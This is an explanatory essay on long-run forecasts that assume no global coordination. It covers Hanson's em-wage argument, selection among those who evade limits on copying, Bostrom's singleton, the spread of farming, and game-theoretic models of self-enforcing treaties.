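# Assuming No Global Coordination in Long-Run Forecasts

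## What it means to assume that the world will not coordinate

Long-run forecasts describe societies decades, centuries or even longer from now. Forecasters usually suppose that some new technology exists, then work out how people, firms and states would behave once they had it. They also have to decide how much the world's powerful actors will act together, and some start by assuming that they mostly will not. On this assumption, countries, companies and individuals each pursue their own interests, and competition among them determines the outcome. Global coordination means arrangements that make nearly all of the world's powerful actors keep to a common rule, including those who would gain by breaking it. Forecasters who assume no coordination treat such arrangements as an exception that needs an argument.

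The best-known forecast of this type is by Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. *The Age of Em* (Hanson 2016) describes an economy that runs on ems, which are computer emulations of particular human brains. To make an em, engineers scan a person's brain, record its cells and their connections, and run a model that responds to the world much as that person would. Ems can do jobs, and anyone with an em's file and spare hardware can copy it, including its skills and memories. Hanson's central result is that em wages fall almost to the cost of keeping an em running. He had reached this result by 1994, and in both the early and later versions it holds only if nobody stops the copying.

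### How copying drives wages down

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, illustrated the mechanism with a contract lawyer who has become an em (an "upload" in his older term). Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. She doesn't care whether there are more people like her, so she considers only whether the copy would find its life worth living. That depends on whether its wages, plus interest on any initial savings, would cover some minimum standard of living. If lawyers earn well above that minimum, the copy could even start in debt for its own hardware and still live above it. She keeps agreeing to be copied, and each new lawyer lowers wages a little. Copying stops when the wage reaches the lowest that any capable em lawyer will accept. Most ems could refuse to work for that wage without changing the result, because a few willing ones can fill the market with their copies. Hanson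 added in a footnote that there must be enough of these willing ems that they cannot conspire to keep wages up. The argument therefore already assumes no coordination among the lawyers, before any question of governments arises.

Hanson expected selection to favor ems willing to work for bare survival, though few able people today would. Ems who accept low pay and value life even when it is hard leave more copies than ems who do not, and lenders who finance copies look for such borrowers. This would push ems down to the subsistence level, the income just sufficient to keep a worker, human or digital, in existence. For an em, this covers hardware, energy, cooling and space. Hanson expected competition to eliminate only spending that does not pay for itself in better work, so ems would not become as poor as possible.

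In an interview for Gizmodo's *What Will Life Be Like When Digital Brains Outnumber Humans?*, he described the wage as a sum, which in symbols is

w = h + T/n + e

Here h is the cost of renting and running the hardware for one em brain, T is the cost of training an em for the job, n is the number of copies that share the training, and e is the extra needed to get two productive ems to compete for that kind of work. If a thousand copies share $1,000 of training, it adds a dollar per em, so the middle term is tiny for common jobs. Hanson's looser estimate in the book is that once about a thousand scanned humans compete for jobs, and about a thousand useful tweaks to their minds exist, almost all wages fall to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. Such wages are therefore accurately described as "near subsistence". He points out that most humans before the industrial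 era lived on such incomes, and that ems earning them need not go hungry or fall ill.

Hanson set the same argument in a longer history when he spoke to David Wright in the podcast episode *Robin Hanson on Distant Futures and Aliens*. He said that people are rich now because wealth has grown faster than population for a few centuries, which was possible because nobody found a faster way to make people. He argued that factories that make workers would reverse this, and the number of workers would then grow until wages fell to subsistence, unless people "coordinate strongly somehow".

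He also told Wright that to predict what rich creatures will do, one has to know what they want, but that with poor creatures it is enough to know what they must do to survive. Because he expects ems to be poor, he can say much about their working hours, careers and attitudes. If some authority limited the number of ems, they would have income to spare. A forecaster would then need to know their tastes and the authority's aims, and much of the book's detail would no longer be justified.

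### Bans and taxes

Hanson's 1994 essay did consider politics. He expected voters to react badly to wage competition from "machine-people" and thought governments might forbid ems or restrict their copying. But without a world government or strong agreements among many states, he wrote, some country would develop ems anyway, and bans elsewhere would only delay the change. Even a world government might miss covert copying hidden by encryption. He also thought delay would make the transition more sudden and favour the earliest ems even more heavily, because computers would keep getting cheaper in the meantime.

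He thought politicians who felt bound to act would do better to tax ems and their copies than to ban them, and to give the proceeds to people who lost their livelihoods. Total wealth would then grow more slowly than with free copying, but faster than with no ems. He cautioned that especially heavy taxes might be unwise, because they would set ems apart from the rest of society and make revolt more likely. He also noted that political systems often fail to find deals that benefit everyone, and that the tax would, per head, take from the poor and give to the relatively rich.

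On Hanson's own logic, a tax of this kind would not raise em living standards. Copying would continue until the wage equalled subsistence plus the tax, leaving fewer ems, each still near subsistence, and a transfer to humans. To make ems better off, somebody would have to limit their number and let them keep the wages above subsistence. Hanson made nearly the same point to James Hughes, a bioethicist who had attacked the essay as a "dismal, elitist utopia". In *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes 2007), published after an email argument the year before, Hughes proposed limits on working hours, collective bargaining and a guaranteed share of each em's computing time for its own use. Hanson replied that wages far above the cost of making an em would require preventing most ems from existing. The two agreed that such a policy would need global governance.

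In his 2016 book, Hanson kept the same structure but shifted the emphasis to enforcement. He writes that strong global coordination to regulate copying could prevent the low-wage outcome, but that it would require strong surveillance, which is hard to manage. Stronger global governance and laws against copying appear late in the book, among the variations on the main scenario.

### Why each actor may copy although all would rather not

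A government might dislike the whole prospect and still permit copying because of a collective action problem. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes this as a situation where one actor gets all the benefit of an action while a group bears at least part of the downside.

In an invented example, ten countries each decide whether to permit em copying. A country that permits it gains 5 units from the new industry but makes each of the ten, itself included, lose 1 unit through falling wages and whatever else people dislike about the change. If no country permits copying, every country stays at 0. If one does, it ends up with 5 − 1 = 4 and the other nine with −1 each. If all ten do, each ends up with 5 − 10 = −5. Whatever the others choose, a country is 4 units better off permitting copying, so all ten permit it and end up at −5, when they could have had 0.

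A country that goes ahead while the rest hold back is a defector, meaning an actor that gains by breaking a common rule or staying outside it. A common rule can hold here only if something changes the incentives, such as a penalty larger than 4 or a benefit worth more than 4 that only members of the agreement receive.

Hanson would dispute the cost figure. He argued in 1994 that total wealth would rise, and that nearly everyone who owned shares in the new economy, and not only their own labour, could end up better off. If the cost in the example is lowered from 1 to 0.3, universal copying leaves every country 2 units better off, and there is no problem to solve. But countries permit copying under either figure, so a reader can reject Hanson's favourable view of the em world and still accept his forecast of it.

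Guive Assadi, who wrote the paper at the Center for the Governance of AI, uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future in which competition between actors takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. His historical example is the spread of farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than foragers, but farming fed more people per acre, and the larger populations tended to win fights over land. Over thousands of years, foragers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. The term does not imply that the result is bad, and it does not cover all competition. For example, competition between firms under rules that somebody set up for a purpose is part of a chosen future.

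Assadi lists three things that could in principle prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among many states, and a strong defensive advantage, meaning that technology makes territory or resources much easier to hold than to seize. With such an advantage, a community could ignore its competitors and live as it liked.

### Hanson's reasons for leaving coordination out

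Several of Hanson's reasons concern method. He wants a baseline scenario that a forecaster works out first and measures variations against, and he wants it simple so that the variations are easy to work out. In the exchange with Hughes, he called this ordinary practice among economic theorists, who build the simplest model that captures a situation and then add influences and policies one at a time. The simplest model usually has little regulation, and he insisted that starting there was not a recommendation. Hughes still doubted that the essay could be neutral about democratic deliberation and state intervention when it passed over them.

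Hanson says that he gives each parameter in the book either its most likely value or one simple enough to support further analysis, and his example is competitive markets with low regulation. Only the values he picks as most likely are claims about the future. In 2007 he gave both reasons for assuming low regulation, saying that it is easier to analyse and that actual regulation is usually light. According to the interviewer in the Los Angeles Review of Books' *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, he puts the odds of a completely accurate forecast below one in a thousand.

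Another reason is that Hanson thinks coordination would be too difficult. He argues in the book that to keep evolution from deciding the outcome, people would have to control almost all reproduction and enforce that control everywhere. He considers this beyond human abilities now and for a long while to come, although he grants that those abilities have improved greatly over time. He adds that half-measures tend to select for defectors who can get round them. He told Wright that no one in the past chose or voted on the large-scale shape of society. In the same way, he said, one person will make the first em and another the hundredth without anybody deciding that there should be a billion.

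Hanson accepts that all this could be refuted, and told Wright that doing so would require showing that people will learn to foresee such changes, decide on them together and carry out the decision. He even allowed that a central government could suppress many kinds of competition across a planet or a solar system, but thought this would become much harder once colonists left for other stars. In his book, he writes that in the very distant future our descendants might create a government spanning the universe that strictly regulates reproduction, or many local governments, each too secure to dislodge, might all enforce similar limits. He expects living standards to settle near subsistence for good only if neither happens. Whether these reasons justify the baseline depends partly on the historical record.

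### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"The world will not coordinate" can mean that there is no world government, or that nobody enforces a worldwide rule on the matter in question, here the copying of ems. People also use it loosely to mean that markets inside each country are competitive. Hanson's baseline scenario includes all three conditions, but his wage forecast does not depend on all of them.

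The absence of a world government is neither necessary nor sufficient for Hanson's result that wages fall. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word "singleton" for a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. As Hughes summarised the idea in his exchange with Hanson, the agency could be a democratic or despotic world government, a super-AI, or even a moral code, provided that it prevails everywhere. Wages would still fall under a singleton that allowed copying or failed to detect it. States without a singleton could prevent the fall by treaty, or by passing similar laws and enforcing them, as Hanson's secure local governments do.

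Competitive domestic markets matter less than one might expect. Suppose every country allowed only a state monopoly to run ems. No domestic firms would compete for their labour, but the monopolies would still compete with one another in trade and war. Each would have reason to run every em whose work covered its cost, and to spend no more on it than the work required. This rivalry would push wages back to near subsistence, at least in states that felt the pressure. Under a worldwide cap on copies, by contrast, fierce competition within every country would raise em wages, because employers would be bidding for scarce workers.

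The wage forecast requires that there be no enforced worldwide limit on copying. This still allows a great deal of cooperation, which Hanson's scenario includes. Clans, each made up of all the copies of one original human, regulate their members' behaviour and are legally responsible for them, and em firms are larger and better coordinated than today's. Hanson even expected some families of copies to decide centrally how many copies to make, to control the price of their labour. Such a family can keep its price up only while no rival family offers the same skill for less.

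The claim also covers a short time. Hanson expects the em era to last perhaps a year or two by the calendar, with the economy doubling every month or so, so a treaty that took a decade to negotiate would arrive after the era ended. But the typical em runs at about a thousand times human speed, so it would experience a thousand years or more in which to reach an agreement.

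## Why limits that cover only part of the world may fail

Hanson expects an agreement to limit the copying of ems to fail if a few countries stay outside it, even if most countries enforce the limit at home and nearly everyone wants it to work. He reasons that whoever escapes the limit will multiply while everyone else holds back.

### The selection argument

The argument has four steps. Actors differ in whether they obey a limit and in how good they are at getting round it (variation). Their children, copies or successors tend to behave as they did (inheritance). Those who evade the limit grow faster than those who obey it (differential growth). Eventually the evaders and their descendants make up most of the population, and the limit binds only a shrinking minority (takeover). This can happen even if the evaders don't intend it and are very few at the start.

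In *The Age of Em*, Hanson uses this argument against people who hope humanity will break free of its genetic programming by deliberately choosing its future. He replies that evolution needs only variation and differential selection, so it continues even when people make choices that defy it. He adds that partial control can backfire. A government that sets different reproduction limits for different people can select for those who are good at avoiding the limits. If it instead allocates the right to reproduce in proportion to political power, it can select for people who are good at getting and keeping power.

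In an invented example, a thousand clans of ems agree to run no more than a thousand copies each, for a total of a million ems. Ten of the clans secretly keep copying. At first they make up 1% of the population, and nobody notices much difference. But their copies are just as willing to cheat, and their number grows each month.

### How long a takeover takes

Let s be the unrestrained group's share of the population at the start, and r the difference between its growth rate and everyone else's. The ratio of unrestrained to restrained members starts at s/(1 − s) and is multiplied by e^(rt) after a time t. The group makes up half the population when this ratio reaches 1, which happens at

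t = ln((1 − s)/s) / r

For the ten clans, s is 1% and the logarithm is about 4.6. If they grow 2% a year faster than the rest, they reach a half share after about 230 years. If they double every month while the rest do not grow, r is about 0.69 per month and they reach a half share in about 6.6 months.

| Starting share | Growing 2% a year faster | Doubling monthly while the rest stand still |
|---|---|---|
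| 1% | about 230 years | about 6.6 months |
| 0.01% | about 460 years | about 13.3 months |

The starting share makes little difference. A group a hundred times smaller needs only twice as long, so catching 99 out of every 100 evaders at the outset only causes a delay. The group also looks harmless for most of that time. One that starts at 0.01% and doubles monthly is still below 1% after six months, but reaches 29% after twelve.

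Hanson roughly estimates that an economy of ems (emulated human brains) would double every month, which means growing about a hundredfold in 6.6 months. The law-abiding clans would also be ems, and at about 1,000 times human speed they would experience those months as about 550 years, although the same growth seems hopelessly fast for a government of ordinary humans.

### Where the argument can break

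Everything above assumes that evaders pass on their tendency to evade. For ems this is close to certain, since a copy begins with the original's memories and personality. Bostrom (2004) pointed out in *The Future of Human Evolution* that copies also need no time to grow up, so a population of ems might double in days or less.

Human groups pass on their habits less reliably. Bostrom's example of a fast-growing group is the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that opposed birth control and averaged nine children per woman. If all nine survived and married within the sect, it would grow to 4.5 times its size each generation. If seven of the nine left, it would only replace itself. Slate Star Codex's *Cultural Evolution 2* (2015) describes such cases as a race between a minority's growth and the majority's ability to assimilate it. The post's readers had trouble naming a historical case in which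 the minority won by growth alone, because populations that replaced others, such as the Anglo-Saxons in England, had usually invaded as well.

Habits also spread by persuasion, without any births. One commenter on Overcoming Bias, Hanson's blog, objected that slavery went out of fashion although few people died in the process. Persuasion can bring evaders back under the rule or tempt people who had been obeying it to break it.

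Copying an em's file takes almost no resources, but evaders need hardware, power and cooling for each copy they run. If an embargo kept chips out, the ten clans could grow only as fast as they could make their own chips. If that meant doubling every two years, they would need about 13 years to reach half the population instead of 6.6 months, and the rest of the world might well grow in the meantime.

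Readers of Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, have argued over the same point about human societies. Nothing Human's *Considerations on Cultural Drift* summarises his forecast that the present civilisation will decline and that insular groups with high birth rates, such as the Amish or the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews), will repopulate the earth over hundreds of years. One commenter on the blog objected that both groups survive only under the protection of the societies around them. Another answered that both existed long before their neighbours pulled ahead technologically, though they lived less well. A third called the forecast a naive extrapolation that would break down within decades. Someone, evidently Hanson, replied that he had called it a "straightforward projection" to admit that it was naive, and that he did not think it very likely, only more likely than any other specific scenario.

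The majority may also fight back. If it finds evaders and shuts them down at a rate m, their share grows at r − m instead of r, and it shrinks if m is larger than r. When evaders grow 2% a year faster than everyone else, an ordinary police force could remove 3% of them a year, which would halve their numbers relative to the majority about every 70 years. When evaders double every month, the majority has to remove more than half of them every month. Removing 60% shrinks them by a fifth each month, but removing 40% still lets them grow by a fifth, and a group that began with a 1% share reaches half in about 25 months.

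Assuming a constant m probably favors the majority too much, because the police catch careless evaders first and the ones who remain are better at hiding. This is the selection effect that worries Hanson. The majority can improve too, and the argument doesn't establish which side improves faster.

Countries that accept the limits may be unwilling to punish those that evade them. The evaders may be useful trading partners, or punishing them may hurt whichever country acts first. The evaders may also be dangerous. Assadi notes that North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's GDP but far more than a twentieth of its political influence, because it has nuclear weapons and artillery within reach of Seoul. A small state outside an agreement on ems could deter enforcement in a similar way.

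### Bostrom's argument that only a singleton would be enough

A capable government might meet all these conditions within its own borders, but Bostrom argues in his paper that this would not be enough unless other governments did the same.

Bostrom is concerned about more than wages. In one scenario, uploads outsource more and more of their mental work to specialised modules, because doing their own arithmetic or making their own decisions is less efficient. This could end in a rich and highly complex society in which nobody is conscious. In another, workers remain conscious but have no time for humour, love, games or art, because constant drudgery pays better. Bostrom calls agents that keep their consciousness and such interests "eudaemonic". He does not predict either outcome, but he claims that if competition favours non-eudaemonic agents, they will win even if they start as a minority.

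The first of two remedies he considers is to stop such agents from ever arising. Careful checking could prevent copying errors, but minds also change as they learn, grow and enhance themselves, and preventing that might require a completely static society. Even without such changes, he thinks some people alive today would happily copy themselves many times and give up their leisure. He sees no practical and ethical way to make them disappear, and calls this remedy a non-starter.

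The other remedy is to change economic incentives. Banning the outsourcing of mental functions would be crude, because outsourcing is productive. Bostrom prefers to tax it and subsidise eudaemonic minds, with the tax high enough for those minds to keep thriving. He doubts that a free market alone would protect them. Stronger agents might rob them or capture the government, the minds' values might drift over generations, and people who want such minds to exist in the far future would each leave others to pay for them.

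A country that adopted these policies would produce less than it could. Rivals that cared only about output would pull ahead, so selection would act on countries instead of individuals. Over time the countries with these policies would fall further behind or abandon them, and Bostrom adds that they might abandon them early if they saw the decline coming. A singleton has no rivals, so it could keep the policies indefinitely.

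Whether limits that cover only part of the world fail depends mainly on whether growing more slowly than a rival means losing to it. Bostrom argues that eudaemonic agents could be outcompeted either by losing their resources and dying out, or by keeping what they have while their share of the total falls. He doubts that they could protect their property forever, and he considers even the milder outcome a disaster, because faster growers would take the resources nobody yet owns, above all in space. A country that only wanted its own ems to live well might not mind a falling share if nobody could conquer it. Assadi counts this defensive advantage as one alternative to world government, and strong coordination among states as another. He and Bostrom differ less on coordination than it seems, because Bostrom's singleton can be a stable alliance of leading powers.

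Bostrom also allows that open conflict might not wipe out the eudaemonic agents. Unlike plants or animals, they could form alliances, and if minds could bind themselves permanently to an alliance, some might join the winning side and be safe from then on. But the winning alliance would be a kind of singleton, reached by a wasteful and dangerous route. He ends by warning that a singleton, his own proposed remedy, could also make an oppressive regime global and permanent.

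### The spread of farming

Assadi's main historical case, the replacement of foraging by farming, fits the four steps well. Some groups farmed and others did not, children learned their parents' way of life, and farmers multiplied faster. Farmers weaned children earlier and had shorter gaps between births, according to *Population Genetics and Signatures of Selection in Early Neolithic European Farmers*. Foragers could not stop them, and Assadi argues that global coordination was impossible with Stone Age technology.

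The formula gives a plausible date for the takeover. In his book, Hanson estimates that forager populations doubled about every 250,000 years and farming populations about every 1,000. If farmers began with 1% of the population, they would reach half in 6,000 to 7,000 years. But these rates are averages over whole eras, and farming could spread much faster in one region. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* (Parkinson, Stoddart and colleagues, 2023) dates the first farms in south-eastern Italy to about 8,100 years ago, and farming was established across the central Mediterranean roughly 600 years later. Hanson also notes that many of the new farmers were foragers who had switched, and conversion speeds up a takeover just as births do.

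Assadi calls the change to farming unchosen partly because early farmers were in worse health than foragers. Much of the evidence comes from skeletons, since poor food and illness in childhood can stunt growth. Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016), in *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, measured 407 adults from Central and Southeast Europe. The earliest farmers were smaller than the foragers before them, and their descendants took about 6,000 years to recover. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a systematic review that found declining stature in 14 analyses covering Europe, Africa, the Middle East, Asia and the Americas. In some regions, though, stature held steady or rose. *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* attributes the usual decline to narrower diets, a higher risk of famine, and infections in settled villages.

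Parkinson and colleagues later studied the stature of 361 people across 30,000 years and found that height in the central Mediterranean had been falling long before anyone farmed there. The decline steepened about 9,000 years ago, some 900 years before the first farms, and height reached its lowest point about 6,500 years ago. Farming therefore cannot fully explain the decline, at least in that region.

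In *Long-term trends in human body size track regional variation in subsistence transitions*, Stock, Pomeroy and colleagues (2023) compared 3,507 skeletons from 366 sites. They questioned the usual inference that shorter bodies mean worse health, because it ignores the complexity of the change in diet and culture and other possible causes of small size. According to Western University's *Milk consumption increased ancient human body size, finds study* (2023), people grew larger between 7,000 and 2,000 years ago in regions where genes for digesting milk in adulthood became common, against the trend elsewhere.

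These findings weaken the claim that almost nobody would have chosen farming, at least for the places and periods in which farmers did well. They weaken the selection argument much less, because it depends on farmers having multiplied faster, not on their health. The evidence for faster growth is good. Parkinson and colleagues cite genetic studies estimating that population growth increased fivefold after people took up farming in Europe, Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. Their own count of radiocarbon dates also shows a boom after farming arrived, but a decline of about a thousand years followed.

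### Why selection looks weak today

Little in modern life looks like a struggle in which the fastest breeders win. People in rich countries could raise many more children than they do. Hanson calls this period a "dreamtime", a brief era when people act on beliefs and values that do not help them leave descendants. In his 2009 essay introducing the idea, quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Dreamtime Drift*, he wrote that rich people have "larger buffers of wealth to cushion our mistakes". In his book, he adds that social change now outpaces both genetic and cultural adaptation.

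Assadi agrees that the modern world shows plenty of choice. For example, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and looser rules would probably make those countries more competitive. He explains that fast technical change protects such choices because an institution that gives an advantage at one level of technology may be useless at the next, so it rarely has time to displace its rivals. By the takeover formula, a group growing 2% a year faster than the rest needs about 230 years to go from 1% to half. A world economy that doubles every 15 years would double about 15 times in that period, and the group's advantage is unlikely to survive so much change intact.

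Wealth protects people in this way only while the economy grows faster than the population, which would soon stop being true if ems copied themselves freely. Even without ems, growth at the present pace cannot last long by historical standards. An economy that doubled every 15 years would be about 10^20 times larger after a thousand years, and both Hanson and Assadi expect physical limits to stop growth eventually. Population could then catch up until incomes fell to subsistence, and slower technical change would give selection time to work.

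This argument does not establish when stronger selection would return, and for ordinary human populations that could be centuries away. Hanson has since written that in his essay he thought too little about how the effects would change during the dreamtime, and about how hard and painful a return to stronger selection might be. With ems, he expects the return to come quickly. The ten cheating clans would need fewer than seven doublings to reach half the population. Because he expects the em economy to grow mainly by adding ems and less by innovation, the conditions that favoured the clans at the start would probably still hold by then.

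## When agreements without an enforcer hold

Countries that want to limit the copying of ems need a treaty they will keep even though no higher authority can enforce it. FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, pointed out in a chapter on environmental treaties that an injured country can go to the International Court of Justice, but nobody can force the offender to defend itself there or accept a punishment. Firms that fix prices illegally face the same difficulty, since no court will enforce their agreement. Such agreements last only if they are self-enforcing, meaning that each party prefers to keep the agreement without being compelled from outside.

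### How many countries a treaty can hold

In the early 1990s the economist Scott Barrett modelled treaties on shared problems such as pollution, where every country benefits from every other country's efforts. In the simplest version, N identical countries each receive

bQ − cq²/2

Here q is how much the country cuts its own pollution (its abatement), Q is the total abatement of all N countries, b is what a country gains from each unit of that total, and c determines how fast its own costs rise.

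A country acting alone abates until another unit would cost more than the country's own benefit from it, b, which happens at q = b/c. If k countries sign a treaty and maximise their combined payoff, each also counts the benefit to the other members and abates k times as much. Outsiders still abate b/c. The treaty is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

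To find the stable sizes, measure abatement in units of b/c and payoffs in units of b²/c. A country that leaves a treaty of k members cuts its own abatement from k to 1. The other k − 1 members now have one partner fewer to consider, so each of them abates one unit less. The leaver loses the benefit of 2(k − 1) units of abatement and saves (k² − 1)/2 in costs. It stays only if

2(k − 1) ≥ (k² − 1)/2

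Dividing both sides by k − 1 gives 2 ≥ (k + 1)/2, so k can be at most 3. This limit does not depend on b, c or the number of countries in the world.

The table shows the payoffs for ten countries when b and c both equal 1.

| Members of the treaty | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 9.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 15.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 21.5 |
| 5 | 17.5 | 29.5 |
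| 8 | 34 | 65.5 |
| 9 | 41.5 | 81.5 |
| 10 | 50 | – |

A member deciding whether to leave compares its payoff with what an outsider gets when the treaty has one fewer member. In a treaty of three, each member gets 11.5 and would get the same outside a treaty of two, so it has no reason to leave. FAO assumes that a country joins if its payoff is the same either way. A fourth country's payoff would fall from 15.5 to 14 if it joined, so it stays out. If all ten cooperated, each would get 50, but a country that left would get 81.5.

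The treaty of three raises the world total from 95 to 143, while full cooperation would raise it to 500. The treaty therefore achieves about 12% of the possible gain. In a world of 200 countries, a treaty of three would achieve about 0.03% of the possible gain.

Actual treaties often have far more than three members. Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, reports that economists have called this mismatch the "Paradox of International Agreements". It arises partly because the number three comes from a particular cost and benefit function. FAO lists other functions for which the stable number of members ranges from zero to all N countries. But when there are many countries, a treaty that most of them sign improves little on what they would have done anyway.

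The result also depends on what a country expects to happen after it leaves. In Barrett's model, it expects the remaining members to stay. Harstad describes other models in which countries are "farsighted" and consider how large the treaty will eventually be. A treaty of four would shrink to three, so a country leaving a treaty of five expects three members to remain, not four. It would get 15.5 outside and 17.5 inside, so it stays. By the same reasoning, the next stable sizes are 8, 13 and 20. In the ten-country example, a treaty of eight would capture about three quarters of the possible gain. These models assume that a country that has left cannot rejoin, which is implausible for most treaties.

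### What repetition changes

Countries and firms usually deal with one another many times, so the others can later punish a party that cheats. Price fixing is a simple example. Suppose n equal firms sell the same product and together earn a monopoly profit of M per period, so each gets M/n. A firm that secretly charges slightly less than the agreed price takes the whole market and earns nearly M, but only for one period. The others then cut their prices too, and no firm makes a profit again.

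How much the future losses matter depends on the discount factor, written δ, which is the value today of a dollar due next period. Keeping to the agreement is worth M/n in every period, or M/(n(1 − δ)) in total. This is at least as much as the M from cheating if

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

The threshold is 0.5 for two firms, 0.9 for ten and 0.99 for a hundred. It rises because, with more firms, each has a smaller share of the market to lose and a larger share to take from the others.

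The model assumes that every firm sees any price cut for certain after one period and responds at once, so a "period" is the time it takes to notice and react. At an interest rate of 10% a year, the agreement can hold if this takes up to about seven years with two firms, 13 months with ten, or 38 days with a hundred. The model leaves out new firms entering the market, and bad years in which an honest firm loses customers and suspects its partners.

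Repetition helps a treaty even more than a cartel. Suppose the ten countries in Barrett's example have agreed to abate 10 units each, and one secretly drops to 1. It gets 90.5 until the others notice, and 9.5 in each later period if they then abandon the treaty. Keeping the treaty, which yields 50 per period, is at least as good if δ is 0.5 or more. Harstad shows that this threshold stays at one half however many members there are, because each additional member raises both the gain from cheating and the loss when cooperation ends.

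Governments that discount the future by 5% a year and can detect cheating within a year easily meet this condition. If patience and detection were all that mattered, treaties could solve most global problems of this kind.

### Whether anyone would carry out the punishment

Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, objected that the countries that have to punish a cheater may prefer not to. Diplomats can renegotiate at any time. If carrying out a threat would hurt every country that took part, they will be tempted to forgive the cheater, and a potential cheater can foresee this.

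The ten countries deciding whether to permit em copying illustrate the problem. Each country that permits it gains 5 but lowers every country's payoff by 1, including its own. Suppose all ten have agreed to hold back, and that if any country breaks the agreement, all of them will permit copying permanently. If one country breaks it, carrying out the threat would leave every country at −5 forever, when they could instead agree to start again and return to 0.

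Barrett therefore considers a milder punishment, called "Getting-Even", in which the offender must hold back for a period while the others copy, and then cooperation resumes. The threat isn't credible with nine punishers, because each would get 5 − 9 = −4 during that period but 0 by forgiving the offender at once. With only six countries in the world, the five punishers would each get 5 − 5 = 0, the same as forgiving, and the threat would be just credible. An agreement that includes everyone can therefore survive among at most six countries.

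Lowering the harm makes punishment easier. If each country that permits copying does only 0.55 of harm to each country, each of nine punishers gets 5 − 4.95 = 0.05, which is slightly better than forgiving, so all ten countries can keep the agreement. But universal copying would then leave each of them only 0.5 worse off than a complete ban, so the agreement achieves little. Barrett proves that, in his model, a self-enforcing treaty can include every country only when the gains from cooperation are small.

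A partial treaty is still possible in the original example. If six of the ten countries hold back, they get −4 each and the four outsiders get 1 each. If one of the six left, the other five would gain nothing by holding back, so they would give up too, and the leaver would fall to −5. That threat is credible, but the six get only one unit more each than they would with no treaty. The treaty would not prevent Hanson's low wages either, because the four outsiders could go on copying ems.

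Barrett's assumption that countries always renegotiate may be too strong. A government might punish a cheater out of anger, or to protect its reputation in other disputes, even at a loss to itself. Barrett also treats all countries as identical, and his proof concerns full cooperation, so it does not show how much a partial agreement could achieve in other cases.

He thinks the argument applies less well to illegal cartels, whose members may be unable to meet openly and renegotiate. Secrecy therefore makes their threats more credible, although it also makes cheating harder to detect. Where cartels are legal, firms can sign a contract and have a court enforce it.

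Barrett wrote partly in response to a dispute about whether treaties need sanctions. Abram and Antonia Chayes had argued that treaties rarely authorise sanctions, and that countries comply because of international norms. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied that countries comply because they mostly sign treaties that require little of them. To test the importance of compliance, Barrett assumed that every country keeps whatever it signs. Free riding still limited the treaties, because no norm requires a country to sign. He concluded that a punishment strong enough to deter countries from leaving would also deter them from cheating.

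Harstad thinks compliance can be harder to secure than membership. In the ten-country example, a country that leaves openly gets 81.5 because the others adjust at once, while one that stays and cheats gets 90.5 until the others find out. Harstad and Barrett disagree because Barrett's model treats the delay in detecting cheating as negligible.

### Bargaining before enforcement

Countries must also agree on terms. In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why leaders ever fight, since war is costly and some peaceful settlement should leave both sides better off. He found two obstacles that can stop even rational leaders from reaching such a settlement.

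One obstacle to agreement is private information. Suppose two countries dispute something worth 100, each would suffer losses of 10 in a war, and country A has a 60% chance of winning. A expects 50 from a war and B expects 30, so both prefer any settlement that gives A between 50 and 70. But if A privately knows that its chance is 80%, it expects 70 from fighting and will reject an offer of 55. A can tell B this, but B has reason to doubt it, because a weaker A would make the same claim to get a better deal. Proving the claim might require A to reveal military secrets. Assadi notes that the United States might find it hard to prove its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack without making that ability more vulnerable.

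The other obstacle is commitment. Even if both sides agree that A has a 60% chance of winning a war, B may refuse to give up 60% of the disputed resources, because those resources would make A stronger and nothing would stop A from demanding more. B may prefer to fight while it still has a 40% chance of winning.

A limit on em copying would run into both problems. Governments could hide how many ems they were running, and copying would shift power quickly. The repeated games above assume that a cheater is as easy to punish later as it is today. But a country whose ems double every month may be too strong to punish by the time the others act.

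Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, added that a treaty nearly always has many possible versions, and that countries disagree about which is best and must settle on one before they can enforce it. Earlier theorists had emphasised that countries cooperate more easily when they care about the future, because the threat of retaliation is then a stronger deterrent. Fearon showed that caring about the future also gives countries a reason to bargain harder, since whoever gets the better terms will benefit from them for longer.

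Suppose a treaty produces 10 units a year, which two countries can split 6–4 in favour of either one. A country can accept 4 now or hold out for 6. If its discount factor is 0.95 a year, it gains by waiting up to seven years, provided the other side then gives in. If its discount factor is 0.5, it does better to accept 4 now than to wait even one year. If both countries are patient and each expects the other to yield, they may go without a treaty for years, even though both would have complied with it.

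### Ways to make an agreement hold

A threat to restrict trade can be credible when a threat to stop cooperating is not. Countries that respond to a polluter by polluting more also hurt themselves, while trade restrictions can hurt mainly the offender. In the ten-country pollution example, a country leaving full cooperation gains 31.5, so a penalty would have to take away more than that to deter it. The other nine would each lose 8.5 and would have reason to accept a smaller loss from imposing a penalty, if they expected it to bring the country back. Barrett credits trade sanctions with deterring free riding on the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out ozone-depleting chemicals. Such penalties work only on countries that need the trade, and a country with a fast-growing em economy might soon need it less.

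Minimum participation clauses keep a treaty from taking effect until enough countries have joined. If the pollution treaty took effect only with all ten members, a country that refused would get 9.5 instead of 50, so every country would sign. But if one refused anyway, the other nine could get 41.5 each by going ahead without it, so they would be tempted to drop the clause. Barrett observes that most treaties end up with more members than their clauses require, and suggests that the clauses mainly help countries coordinate when they join.

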